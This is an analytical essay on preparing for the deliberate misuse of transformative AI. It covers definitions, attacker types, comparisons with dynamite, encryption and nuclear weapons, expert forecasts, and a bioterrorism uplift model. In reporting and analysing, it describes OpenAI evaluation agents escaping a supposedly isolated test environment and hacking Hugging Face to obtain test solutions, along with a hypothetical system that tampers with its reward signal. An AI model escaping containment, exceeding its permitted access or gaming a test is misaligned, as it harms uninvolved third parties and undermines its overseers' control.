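# Preparing for the misuse of transformative AI

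## What counts as misuse, and where the question of preparing for it comes from

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI system to cause serious harm or seize power. Examples include a criminal who has a chatbot write code for an attack on a hospital's computers and a government that uses AI to hunt down dissidents. People who study the risks of AI usually distinguish misuse from accidents, in which an AI system does serious harm that nobody intended. They also distinguish it from structural effects, such as job loss or growing inequality, which are harms that result from the wide use of AI rather than from any single misuse or accident.

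The question of how much to prepare for misuse, and how early, predates the AI systems that worry people today. Holden Karnofsky wrote about it in 2016, in a post explaining why Open Philanthropy would make the risks of advanced AI a priority. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, led it for many years, and left in 2024, according to its *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*. His post described the danger of misuse in a single paragraph and returned to it later when discussing what work could already be done.

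### Transformative AI and its risks

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition. AI would count as transformative if it could do, without human help, everything scientists do to develop a technology that then drives such a change. It would also count if it could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of the world's wages, for about what people cost, or if a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, became the main driver of the change.

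An AI could meet this definition without having a human-like mind. It could qualify by excelling in a few branches of science, even if it failed at everything else. The term is therefore broader than "artificial general intelligence", which means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. In a later summary of staff writings, Open Philanthropy described transformative AI as systems that could match or surpass human intelligence and alter the course of civilisation. The change of wording matters for misuse because a narrow system for surveillance or weapons research could meet the 2016 definition but not the later one.

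Readers also tend to picture too small a change. In *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser (2019) complained that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. To show the scale he had in mind, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars. Karnofsky gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing a change that large within 20 years, but allowed that it could be more than a century away.

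In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky sorted the risks into misuse, accidents and "other risks". He used "accidents" mainly to mean that a capable system might pursue its programmed goal in ways its programmers didn't want. In his example, a system trained to maximise a reward signal learns to tamper with the signal instead of doing the task, but looks safe in testing because it lacks the access it would need to tamper with it. The "other risks" were structural effects, above all the loss of jobs to automation. He tentatively ranked these lower because he expected them to arrive gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others.

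### One sentence, three claims

Karnofsky's concern about misuse centered on the technologies AI might help create. AI might speed up research so much that someone develops an enormously powerful tool years early, and "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions" might then get hold of it. He thought the potential damage was "nearly limitless", and might be permanent, if AI accelerated a powerful enough technology by enough. This is a much larger concern than a chatbot giving a criminal a forbidden recipe. He accepted that the odds might be low, but Open Philanthropy looked for improbable events with very high stakes, and he thought this was one.

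He then closed the paragraph with a sentence that holds three separate claims.

Karnofsky wrote that misuse should not dominate thinking about the potential consequences of AI. He expected those consequences to be good on the whole, so benefits such as better medical diagnosis and faster science need attention too, as do accidents and structural effects. Someone who gives misuse a third of their attention can agree with his claim, and so can someone who considers misuse the worst single danger, as long as they think the other consequences together matter more.

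Karnofsky also set the standard that misuse should dominate no more for AI "than for any other powerful technology". This is harder to pin down, because people do not treat powerful technologies alike, and he did not say which ones he had in mind. Electricity and nuclear physics are both powerful, but hardly anyone thinks about electricity mainly in terms of how a malicious person could use it. The standard also fits poorly with his own reason for concern, since a technology that can speed up many others takes on some of their potential for misuse.

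Karnofsky thought it "worth asking" whether anything could be done right away to lay the groundwork for avoiding misuse later. Groundwork here means preparing before a danger is present or well understood, so that later defence is faster or better. Elsewhere in the post he said he preliminarily felt that there was such work to do. He wanted institutions to think through scenarios, work out how governments, companies and individual researchers should react in each, and identify the signs that a scenario was becoming more likely. The misuse of surveillance and drones could be a starting point. He set conditions on work done this early, and he feared that some of it would backfire.

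A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. For example, someone could think that the misuse of AI deserves far more worry than the misuse of other technologies, but that nothing useful could have been done about it in 2016. Someone could also consider misuse a relatively minor concern and still fund groundwork because it costs little.

Karnofsky said he did not think the risks applied to the AI systems of his day. His example of a capable learning system was a DeepMind program that played Atari games. Half of his 20-year window has passed, and AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps on their own, have since broken into a real company's servers.

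### Who might misuse AI, and through which models

Any defence depends on how the attacker gets access to the AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer typically runs it on servers it controls, where it can block requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, have been released. Once people have their own copies, the developer can no longer monitor or block how they use them.

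Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this difference while investigating a break-in in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent records of the attack to frontier models from commercial providers, whose safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then did the analysis on the company's own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, relying on the same freedom that makes such models attractive to attackers.

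A lone attacker usually depends on tools that other people provide, so refusals and account monitoring can stop the attacker if no open-weight model of similar ability is available. Criminals often depend on other people's models too, but they want money, can try many targets and can buy stolen accounts when a provider closes theirs. Better-secured targets and police work that makes the crime unprofitable probably do more against them than any single refusal. Cost deters a terrorist group less if it aims for mass death, so defenders have to guard the materials and equipment an attack requires as well as the model.

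A rich state can train its own model, steal one, or compel a company on its territory to hand one over. A provider's refusals then offer little protection, and the defence has to come from security against theft, from deterrence, and from resilience, which is a society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from an attack, whatever tools the attacker used. The people who run AI companies decide what the model refuses and read the monitoring logs, so neither refusals nor monitoring restrains them. Only checks outside their control can do so, such as laws, independent auditors, or employees whose cooperation they need. Karnofsky's phrase about power-seeking individuals and institutions is broad enough to include them. His colleague Daniel Dewey, in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), more explicitly counted it as misuse if a government or a company gained a strong advantage in AI and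 used it against the interest of most people.

A defence against one of these groups can even help another. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk drawing on his research at OpenAI, used biological weapons as the example. Anyone who fears terrorists will want to keep capable models from being released openly. But Ngo thought that most of the worst biological weapons come from military programmes, which will have AI whether or not anyone releases a model openly. Someone who fears those programmes might therefore want more open models to help defenders. He offered no evidence on how much open models would help defend against a biological attack, so the example does not settle whether to release them. It does show that "preventing AI-enabled bioweapons" is too vague to be a policy unless it specifies whose weapons it is meant to prevent.

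### Three cases at the edge of the definition

A state group that directs an AI agent to spy on foreign organisations is misusing it, however many of the steps the agent carries out alone, because people chose the purpose. This happened in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in 2025. Ngo argued that as AI systems become agents, most misuse will take this form, with someone telling an AI to go off and do something. After that instruction, he said, the events would look much the same as if the AI had gone wrong by itself, "except for the very first bit".

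A single incident can involve both misuse and accident. Suppose the agent, sent to copy a ministry's files, also cripples a hospital network that nobody meant to touch. The spying is misuse, and the damage to the hospital is an accident that happens in the course of it. In a reply to *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), Rob Bensinger proposed that the extreme case, in which someone sets out to become dictator and loses control of the AI, should count as an accident, because what that person wanted no longer affects the outcome.

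By contrast, no person intended the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was measuring how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had made them less likely to refuse such work and ran them in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them, all for "a rather narrow testing goal". The research institute METR counted roughly 700 agents attacking the company over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

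OpenAI's staff had deliberately told AI models to attack a test target, but nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a victim, so the incident was an accident. It closely resembles one that Karnofsky imagined ten years earlier, with agents looking for a way around the task in a setting that gave them more access than anyone had planned. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed" and adds that the effort did not improve the agents' scores. One agent noted in its written reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, but this does not make the incident misuse, because the definition counts only the intentions of people, groups and states.

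"Accident" may still seem too kind a word. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI also acknowledged that one of its teams had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, and that the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how far the agents were communicating with one another. Krueger had objected to the usual vocabulary for such situations. He argued that calling a disaster an accident excuses developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse implies that they wanted it, so neither word describes negligence.

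Steven Byrnes replied to Krueger that people are often blamed for accidents, and that the official inquiry into the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes has the stronger argument about the definition, since a developer can be careless without wanting to cause harm. But Krueger's warning about how people hear the word "accident" still holds.

His larger point was that most of the extreme risk is structural, as with climate change, because companies in a race cut corners and none of them intends the result. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, had already argued that dividing risks into misuse and accidents leaves some out, such as the ways AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence. Their structural perspective is wider than Karnofsky's worry about jobs, and part of it bears directly on misuse, since they wanted analysts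 to ask whether a technology creates dangerous capabilities that spread easily. Someone who misuses AI may be fully to blame for an attack that competition among developers made possible.

These labels made little difference to the victim, Hugging Face, which contained the intrusion, fixed the security holes and reported the matter to law enforcement before it knew whose agents they were. This gives some support to Ngo's case for dropping the distinction. But the distinction did determine how OpenAI, the source of the agents, responded. There was no malicious user to ban or arrest, so OpenAI responded with more alignment training, which aims to make models act as their developers intend, and with better-isolated test environments and closer monitoring of the models' reasoning.

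The last case is a lawful government that uses AI for repression. It might scan its citizens' messages, rank people by loyalty and jail those who organise protests, all under valid statutes and with the proper warrants. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online essay, describes misuse as the use of AI for "some malicious purpose", but these officials might sincerely deny any malice. The definition based on deliberate serious harm fits this case better, because the officials mean to jail peaceful people, and jailing them is a serious harm even when the law permits it.

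Dewey's test would also count this government's conduct as misuse in most circumstances, but the test is both too broad and too narrow. It would include a company that used its lead in AI to overcharge the public, since that is against most people's interest, but this is far from what Karnofsky feared. It could also miss the persecution of a small minority, which might leave most people no worse off. Even under the better definition, people who disagree about politics will disagree about what counts as harm, and therefore as misuse. The same surveillance can find a kidnapper or a dissident, and governments will describe the search for a dissident as if it were a search for a criminal.

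When a lawful government uses AI for repression, it also controls the police and security services that would normally investigate misuse by a terrorist or criminal gang. Resistance has to come from courts and legislatures the government does not control, from companies willing to refuse it service, or from abroad, and it has to come before the government uses the same tools to make itself impossible to remove.

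## Whether AI misuse deserves more weight than the misuse of other technologies

Karnofsky thought misuse should take up no more of our thinking about AI than of our thinking about other powerful technologies, but he did not spell out why. The argument behind this view probably has three premises:

1. People have misused every powerful technology.
2. Societies have mostly adapted, so the benefits have outweighed the harm.
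3. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that made adaptation possible.

If all three premises are true, there is no special reason to focus on the misuse of AI. Karnofsky came close to stating the premise about adaptation when he wrote that economic and technological development had been highly beneficial, often after much pessimism about particular inventions.

His conclusion is about the share of a technology's attention that should go to misuse, not the total amount. In the same post he called AI "something of an outlier" in importance. He could think of no other development as likely to transform the world in the same period, with such a wide gap between its best and worst outcomes. If AI matters ten times as much as some other technology, its misuse can deserve ten times as much work and still make up the same fraction of all work on AI. Someone could therefore accept equal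 shares and still want far more people working on the misuse of AI than on the misuse of drones.

Few people would dispute that every powerful technology has had its abusers. The other two premises are less secure.

### How societies coped with earlier technologies

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the American journalist Derek Thompson (2026) summarised the hopeful reading of history before asking whether it might be wrong. On this reading, new technologies normally set off a race between attack and defence, as guns did with armour and computer viruses with antivirus software, and the race settles down without destroying the world. Industries such as meatpacking and coal mining also went through dangerous early years before regulators imposed order.

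Dynamite fits this pattern, but the adjustment was slow. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867, and it was soon useful to miners, builders and bombers. It was of little use for stopping the bombers, so the response had to come from the police. In a 2026 essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that the wave of terrorism after dynamite's invention spurred the growth of FBI surveillance. The Justice Department set up the FBI's forerunner only in 1908, four decades after Nobel's patent. Society did adapt, but people lost some of their privacy as a result.

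The same problem arose faster with the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers briefly had a complete advantage over defenders, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. According to GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, individual hackers regularly launched worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next) between 1998 and 2005, infecting thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security then made such attacks much harder, and the major attacks of recent years have come from states. But GovAI expects many people to try again if AI lowers the skill required. If GovAI is right, the defences of the past 20 years work partly because most would-be attackers lack the skill to get through them.

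Nuclear weapons fit the premise about adaptation least. Governments built a treaty and an inspectorate to keep the weapons out of most countries' hands, rather than letting them spread and adapting afterward. Kapoor and Narayanan count decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation among the burdens of this effort. The world has so far avoided the worst by letting misuse dominate its thinking about nuclear weapons, so humanity's survival is an example of giving one technology's misuse more weight than that of others.

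### Copying, generality, bottlenecks and defenders

Four properties explain much of why these histories differ: how easily people can copy the technology, how many uses it has, whether attackers need a scarce physical input, and whether it also helps defenders. The table compares AI with nuclear weapons, dynamite, encryption and automated tools that find security holes in software.

| | Copying | Range of uses | Physical bottleneck | Help to defenders |
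|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very hard | Narrow | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Little, apart from deterrence |
| Dynamite | A factory must make each charge | Mining, building, bombs | Weak | Almost none |
| Encryption | Nearly free | Any private data or message | None | Strong |
| Vulnerability finders | Nearly free | Narrow | None | Strong |
| AI | Nearly free after an open release | Very broad | Chips for building models; materials for physical attacks | Varies with the attack |

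Encryption is the best precedent for an easily copied technology like AI. The American government feared that encryption would help criminals hide from the police, so it imposed export controls, proposed that all encryption software include a back door for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. In response, protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan use this history to warn against restricting AI, and the warning is fair about the limits of what governments can enforce.

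Open-weight AI models spread in much the same way. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that users can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on data they choose. But a capable model can help a criminal make plans, while encryption only conceals them. Bomb-making instructions on the early internet may be a closer precedent. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any such instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Even this comparison understates what is new about AI, because a model could help a failed bomb-maker work out what he did wrong, which a page of instructions cannot do.

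The breadth of AI's uses affects the argument in two opposing ways. More good uses make misuse a smaller part of the whole, as Karnofsky assumed. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) notes that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and that the atom's most important political use is the bomb, while most uses of AI will probably be commercial. But breadth also makes AI harder to police than nuclear technology. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, and Klyman and Piliero note that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to keep the two separate. They see no similar line between peaceful and harmful uses of AI, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

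Sources disagree about whether AI has a physical bottleneck. Klyman and Piliero regard advanced chips as a real parallel to uranium, because nobody can train a leading model without them, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. AI Frontiers counters that chips are much harder to withhold than uranium, because smugglers have already moved large numbers of them to China, Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. More importantly, Klyman and Piliero acknowledge that chip controls can limit who builds the most advanced models but do next to nothing about misuse once those models exist, since someone who downloads a finished model avoids the expense of training it.

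Attackers still face practical obstacles in the physical world. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, none of which a chatbot can supply. Most cyberattacks don't require such materials.

Tools that find software vulnerabilities offer the most encouraging precedent. One kind, the fuzzer, feeds a program large amounts of malformed input to see what makes it fail. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such tools have been better than people at finding faults for years and that anyone could download them, yet defenders came to rely on them. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and knew their own systems better than outsiders did. Google has since built language models into its fuzzers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why the next superhuman kind of fault-finding should need exceptional measures if society has already adapted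 to one.

One reason is that a fuzzer only reports a fault. A person still has to work out whether the fault is useful, write the attack and carry it out. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did all of this themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and a hospital without the staff to fix faults gains little from a list of them. Defenders have even less of an advantage in biology. AI can help screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, but no one can fix weaknesses in the human immune system overnight, as they can with software.

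AI Frontiers argues that even the oldest nuclear bomb gives its owner most of the political benefit of having one, whereas AI's value rises gradually with its performance. A hacker with last year's model may therefore lose to a company defending itself with this year's. This reasoning applies less well to pathogens, because a model that is good enough to help someone make a dangerous virus stays good enough when a better model comes out.

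AI therefore matches none of the four precedents, and the safeguards against its misuse depend on the type of attack. Cyberattackers face almost no physical bottleneck, but defenders have the same tools. Biological attackers do face a physical bottleneck, although AI helps defenders less against them. Dynamite had little of either safeguard, but people could tolerate it because a single charge does limited damage. An attack with neither safeguard and no such limit on the damage would be unlike the misuse of earlier technologies.

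### The dispute over whether AI is "normal"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a general-purpose tool, like electricity and the internet, that people can and should control. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, with delays similar to those that slowed the adoption of electricity. Factories took about 40 years to get much out of electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

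The best-known part of their case is that advanced AI will spread slowly, but that is no reason to worry less about misuse. As they acknowledge in their later essay, an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change its habits. The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster change, disputes the claim of slow spread in its rebuttal, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, but who is right hardly matters for misuse.

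Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks an employee into giving away a password. The attacker might ask a model to write a persuasive email, a request that looks innocent. The harm comes from combining the email with stolen personal details and a plan the model never sees. A model strict enough to refuse would be useless to ordinary marketers, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email filters, safer browsers and trained staff. These defences already exist, and they work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

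This is a persuasive description of ordinary crime. It is less helpful about the largest dangers, partly because the analysis excludes military AI on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. That leaves out some of the best-equipped people who might misuse AI.

Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs. Growth is average, American unemployment is below five percent, and radiologists, whose work once looked vulnerable, are seeing their numbers and pay rise. He disagrees with them about risk. By their account, he argues that AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because its dangers emerge from abilities that even the developers did not foresee and that could soon appear in many new fields. He contrasts AI with cars, which changed the world too but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses", and describes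 the view that AI will begin to improve itself.

The point about unforeseen abilities can still trouble a reader who sets self-improvement aside. Dynamite changed little between 1867 and 1900, so the police had decades to learn how to deal with it. If AI acquires a new dangerous ability every year or so, defenders may still be dealing with the last one when the next arrives. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that resilience reduces harm from any source. This is true of backups, faster software repairs and better screening of genetic orders, but resilience offers much less protection against an attack that nobody has thought of.

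Their reply also assumes that someone will pay for the defences. Narayanan's slides, which share the title *AI as Normal Technology* with the essay, answer the question of how prepared the world is for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." The 2026 essay is more pessimistic. It calls the American government's record on resilience underwhelming and says federal action has yet to follow even where the two camps agree, for example on transparency and audits. Societies adapted to earlier technologies because people did the work, and by Kapoor and Narayanan's own account much of the work for AI remains undone.

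Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with Thompson largely about what governments should do, especially whether the danger justifies extraordinary intervention. Critics of the nuclear analogy also focus largely on policy. They show that controlling AI models like uranium would probably fail, but that doesn't make the danger smaller. Klyman and Piliero, who reject nuclear-style controls, still list catastrophic risk among the things that AI and nuclear weapons have in common. On how much misuse should worry people, Thompson is more convincing wherever new abilities arrive faster than defences, while Kapoor and Narayanan are more convincing about familiar crimes such as phishing.

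### An AI risk or a biological one?

Comparing AI with other dangers is also difficult because the same disaster can belong to more than one category. Suppose a terrorist uses a chatbot to correct his mistakes in growing a dangerous virus, then releases it and starts a pandemic. A biosecurity office would call this a biological disaster and an AI institute would call it an AI disaster, and both would be right. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, which draws on a series of expert meetings, reports as a common theme that AI risk "does not sit within any single domain or threat actor". Politics can also link two dangers. The online entry *compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change raising tensions between countries and so setting off a race to build AI.

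Published lists of risks do not always make clear whether a disaster caused by misusing AI counts as an AI risk. Fodor (2020), reviewing Toby Ord's book on existential risk, reports that Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. About ten percentage points of that came from AI that doesn't share human goals, and another three from engineered pandemics. A plague that terrorists made with AI's help seems to belong with the pandemics, since the AI did as they asked. If so, the ten points understate AI's total contribution to the risk.

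Someone with heart disease may smoke, take no exercise and eat badly. Epidemiologists normally define the share due to smoking as the proportion of disease that would disappear if people stopped smoking and everything else stayed the same. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study, explains that the shares for several causes can add up to more than 100%, because the same heart attack may count under each.

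An example with invented numbers shows how much the method matters. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, 73 contain a disaster. In 30 of these, the disaster is an engineered pandemic. The attackers used AI in all 30, but in 20 they would have succeeded without it. Another 15 futures contain a disaster caused by AI that escapes human control, and the remaining 28 contain a nuclear war in which AI played no part.

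| Rule for counting | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count each disaster under every heading it touches | 45 | 30 | 28 | 103 |
| AI and biology offices each leave the pandemics that needed AI to the other | 15 | 20 | 28 | 63 |
| Count the disasters that would not happen without that cause | 25 | 30 | 28 | 83 |

Each counting rule ranks a different danger first. If every disaster counts under each category it involves, AI looks worst, and a funder might spend heavily on keeping AI away from attackers even though 20 of the 30 pandemics would happen anyway. If each office leaves the shared cases to the other, nobody counts ten of the pandemics, and nuclear war ranks first. If AI is counted only for disasters that would not happen without it, it accounts for 25, of which only ten are cases of misuse.

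Those ten are the harm that AI misuse adds, and they are the right quantity for setting priorities because they show what a remedy could achieve. Keeping AI from all terrorists would prevent ten pandemics, while a perfect defence against outbreaks would prevent all thirty. The sum of 83 exceeds the true total because it counts the ten that either remedy would prevent twice, which is harmless as long as nobody treats the sum as a count of disasters. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes a way to make the shares add up to exactly 100%, which might help in dividing up blame. But if it split the ten shared pandemics evenly, it would count only five as preventable by keeping AI from terrorists, when all ten are.

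The answer also depends on which world we compare ours with. The pandemics that AI helps doctors stop should count as a benefit if the comparison is with a world without AI, but not if it is with a world where only attackers lack AI, since doctors have it in both worlds. The second comparison fits Karnofsky's question better, because he asked about misuse and counted the benefits separately. The size of the added harm depends on uplift, which is how much more AI helps an attacker than the tools already available.

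### What forecasters expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is the most direct recent attempt to weigh AI against other catastrophes. The institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and compares the experts' answers with those of the public and of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The ninth wave of the survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

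Experts estimated the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Their answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario, where AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, where AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

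Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed makes things worse because policymakers and society have less time to adapt. This weakens the premise that societies cope, and it led the median expert to estimate a fivefold difference in risk by the end of the century, depending on speed. The two groups disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one killed a tenth of humanity.

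The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about catastrophes of that size from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 15%. The institute calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent, and the median share was about 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. If progress is rapid and these experts are right, AI accounts for most of the risk of such a catastrophe this century, which sets it apart from other technologies that can be misused.

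The experts may still be wrong about the danger, and they may have counted AI's share differently. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share treated the other paths as separate dangers. In the invented example above, AI's share of the 73 disasters is 62% if we count every disaster it touches and 34% if we count only those it adds. Two experts who expected the same future could therefore report very different shares. The rise from 30% to 67% is harder to attribute to differences in counting, because the same people presumably counted the same way in both scenarios.

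These percentages cover every way AI might cause a catastrophe, including systems that escape human control, not just misuse. The institute published no separate figure for deliberate attacks. Someone who doubts that AI will ever turn against its makers, as Narayanan and Kapoor largely do, would lower the 10%, but couldn't tell from the survey how much would remain.

A second survey of experts separated misuse from other dangers, though not cleanly, and its estimates place misuse among the worst risks but not far above the rest. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts rated 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030 and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and organisations stay on their present course. They put "dangerous capabilities" at 21.5%. That category included weapons development and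 cyber offence, but the survey also listed weapons and cyberattacks as a separate category, so one attack could count under both. The survey also defined catastrophe much more loosely, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. MIT Sloan reports that with cost-effective precautions the estimate for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks was 12%, the same as for environmental harm and one point above the figure for inequality and unemployment.

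LEAP used a similarly low bar when it asked about smaller disasters, requesting the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as likely causes. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next. Deliberate human weaponization of AI was in a second tier with transport accidents.

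The panel's categories mix misuse with other kinds of harm, so its ranking doesn't show that it cares little about misuse. Cyberattacks are near the top of the list, and most of them are deliberate, though the break-in at Hugging Face showed that some are not. A military system might also kill people on purpose or by mistake. The low threshold matters too, because infrastructure failures that kill 50 people may be much more common than attacks with a weapon, while an engineered pathogen could be rare and still account for most of the expected deaths.

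The forecasts of cybercrime losses come closer to measuring what AI adds. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the figure for 2022. For 2031, the expert panel's median forecast was $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The $24 billion difference is the extra loss the panel expected from faster progress, beyond the growth it expected even with slow progress.

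## How much AI adds to what an attacker can already do

Uplift, like that extra $24 billion, is a difference: the harm attackers would do with AI minus the harm they would do without it. Each of those harms is the product of three numbers: how many attempts attackers make in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does. So

uplift = (attempts × chance × damage, with AI) − (attempts × chance × damage, without AI).

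Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack, each has a 1% chance of success, and a success kills 10,000 people. That makes 1,000 expected deaths a year. If AI doubles the chance of success, it adds 1,000 deaths. If it only leads five more groups to try, it adds 500. If it does both, it adds 2,000, because the five new groups also have the doubled chance of success. In that case, a researcher who measured only the change in the chance of success would find half the uplift.

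Most studies compare how well people do a task with an AI model and without one, and call the difference uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using the word as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always show. The comparison group usually has internet access, which is sensible because a chatbot adds nothing by repeating what a search engine finds in a minute. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) used this baseline to test an unreleased model with 527 teams of non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

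Many studies report uplift as a ratio, which can mislead. An attacker whose chance of success rises from one in a million to four in a million has a fourfold uplift but will still almost certainly fail.

### From a laboratory skill to an epidemic

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons, and called for research on the whole chain of steps an attacker would need. Righetti (2025) studied that chain for one kind of attack in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. In his scenario, a lone attacker, or a group of up to five people with no state or organisation directing them, makes a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

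His model multiplies six inputs. The table shows four of them for three groups of people. An arrow marks each number he expects AI to change.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would get past practical obstacles and the police | 67% | 26% | 26% |
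| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

(Righetti labels the third row as the share who would be stopped, but his totals only work if it is the share who get through.) The fifth input is a 20% chance that a released virus spreads into an epidemic. The sixth is the death toll from such an epidemic, and his central figure is 2.5 million.

The changes describe an AI that passes two tests. In the first, a trial finds that AI enables ten more graduates in every hundred to produce an influenza virus within three months. In the second, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study. The second test has no visible effect on the table because Righetti assumed that two effects would roughly cancel. Better planning would help people succeed, but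 those who could make a virus only with AI's help would be less capable than those who already could.

Biology PhDs make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model, but multiplying down the columns shows they account for about three-quarters of today's risk. With AI, the risk is much larger, and graduates account for about 60% of it. The next table applies the changes one after another, using Righetti's central estimates.

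| Inputs | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Today's | 0.16% |
| Graduates' success in the laboratory rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs and everyone else also get better in the laboratory | 0.69% |
| More graduates and others decide to try | 1.14% |

The ten-point rise that a trial could measure therefore triples the risk. Almost half of the total increase comes from the last line, where Righetti assumes that more people would attempt an attack if they knew AI made success more likely, which no laboratory trial can test. He found the same interaction when he varied the inputs himself. Raising either the graduates' skill or their willingness left expected deaths in the thousands or low tens of thousands a year, while raising both pushed them past 100,000.

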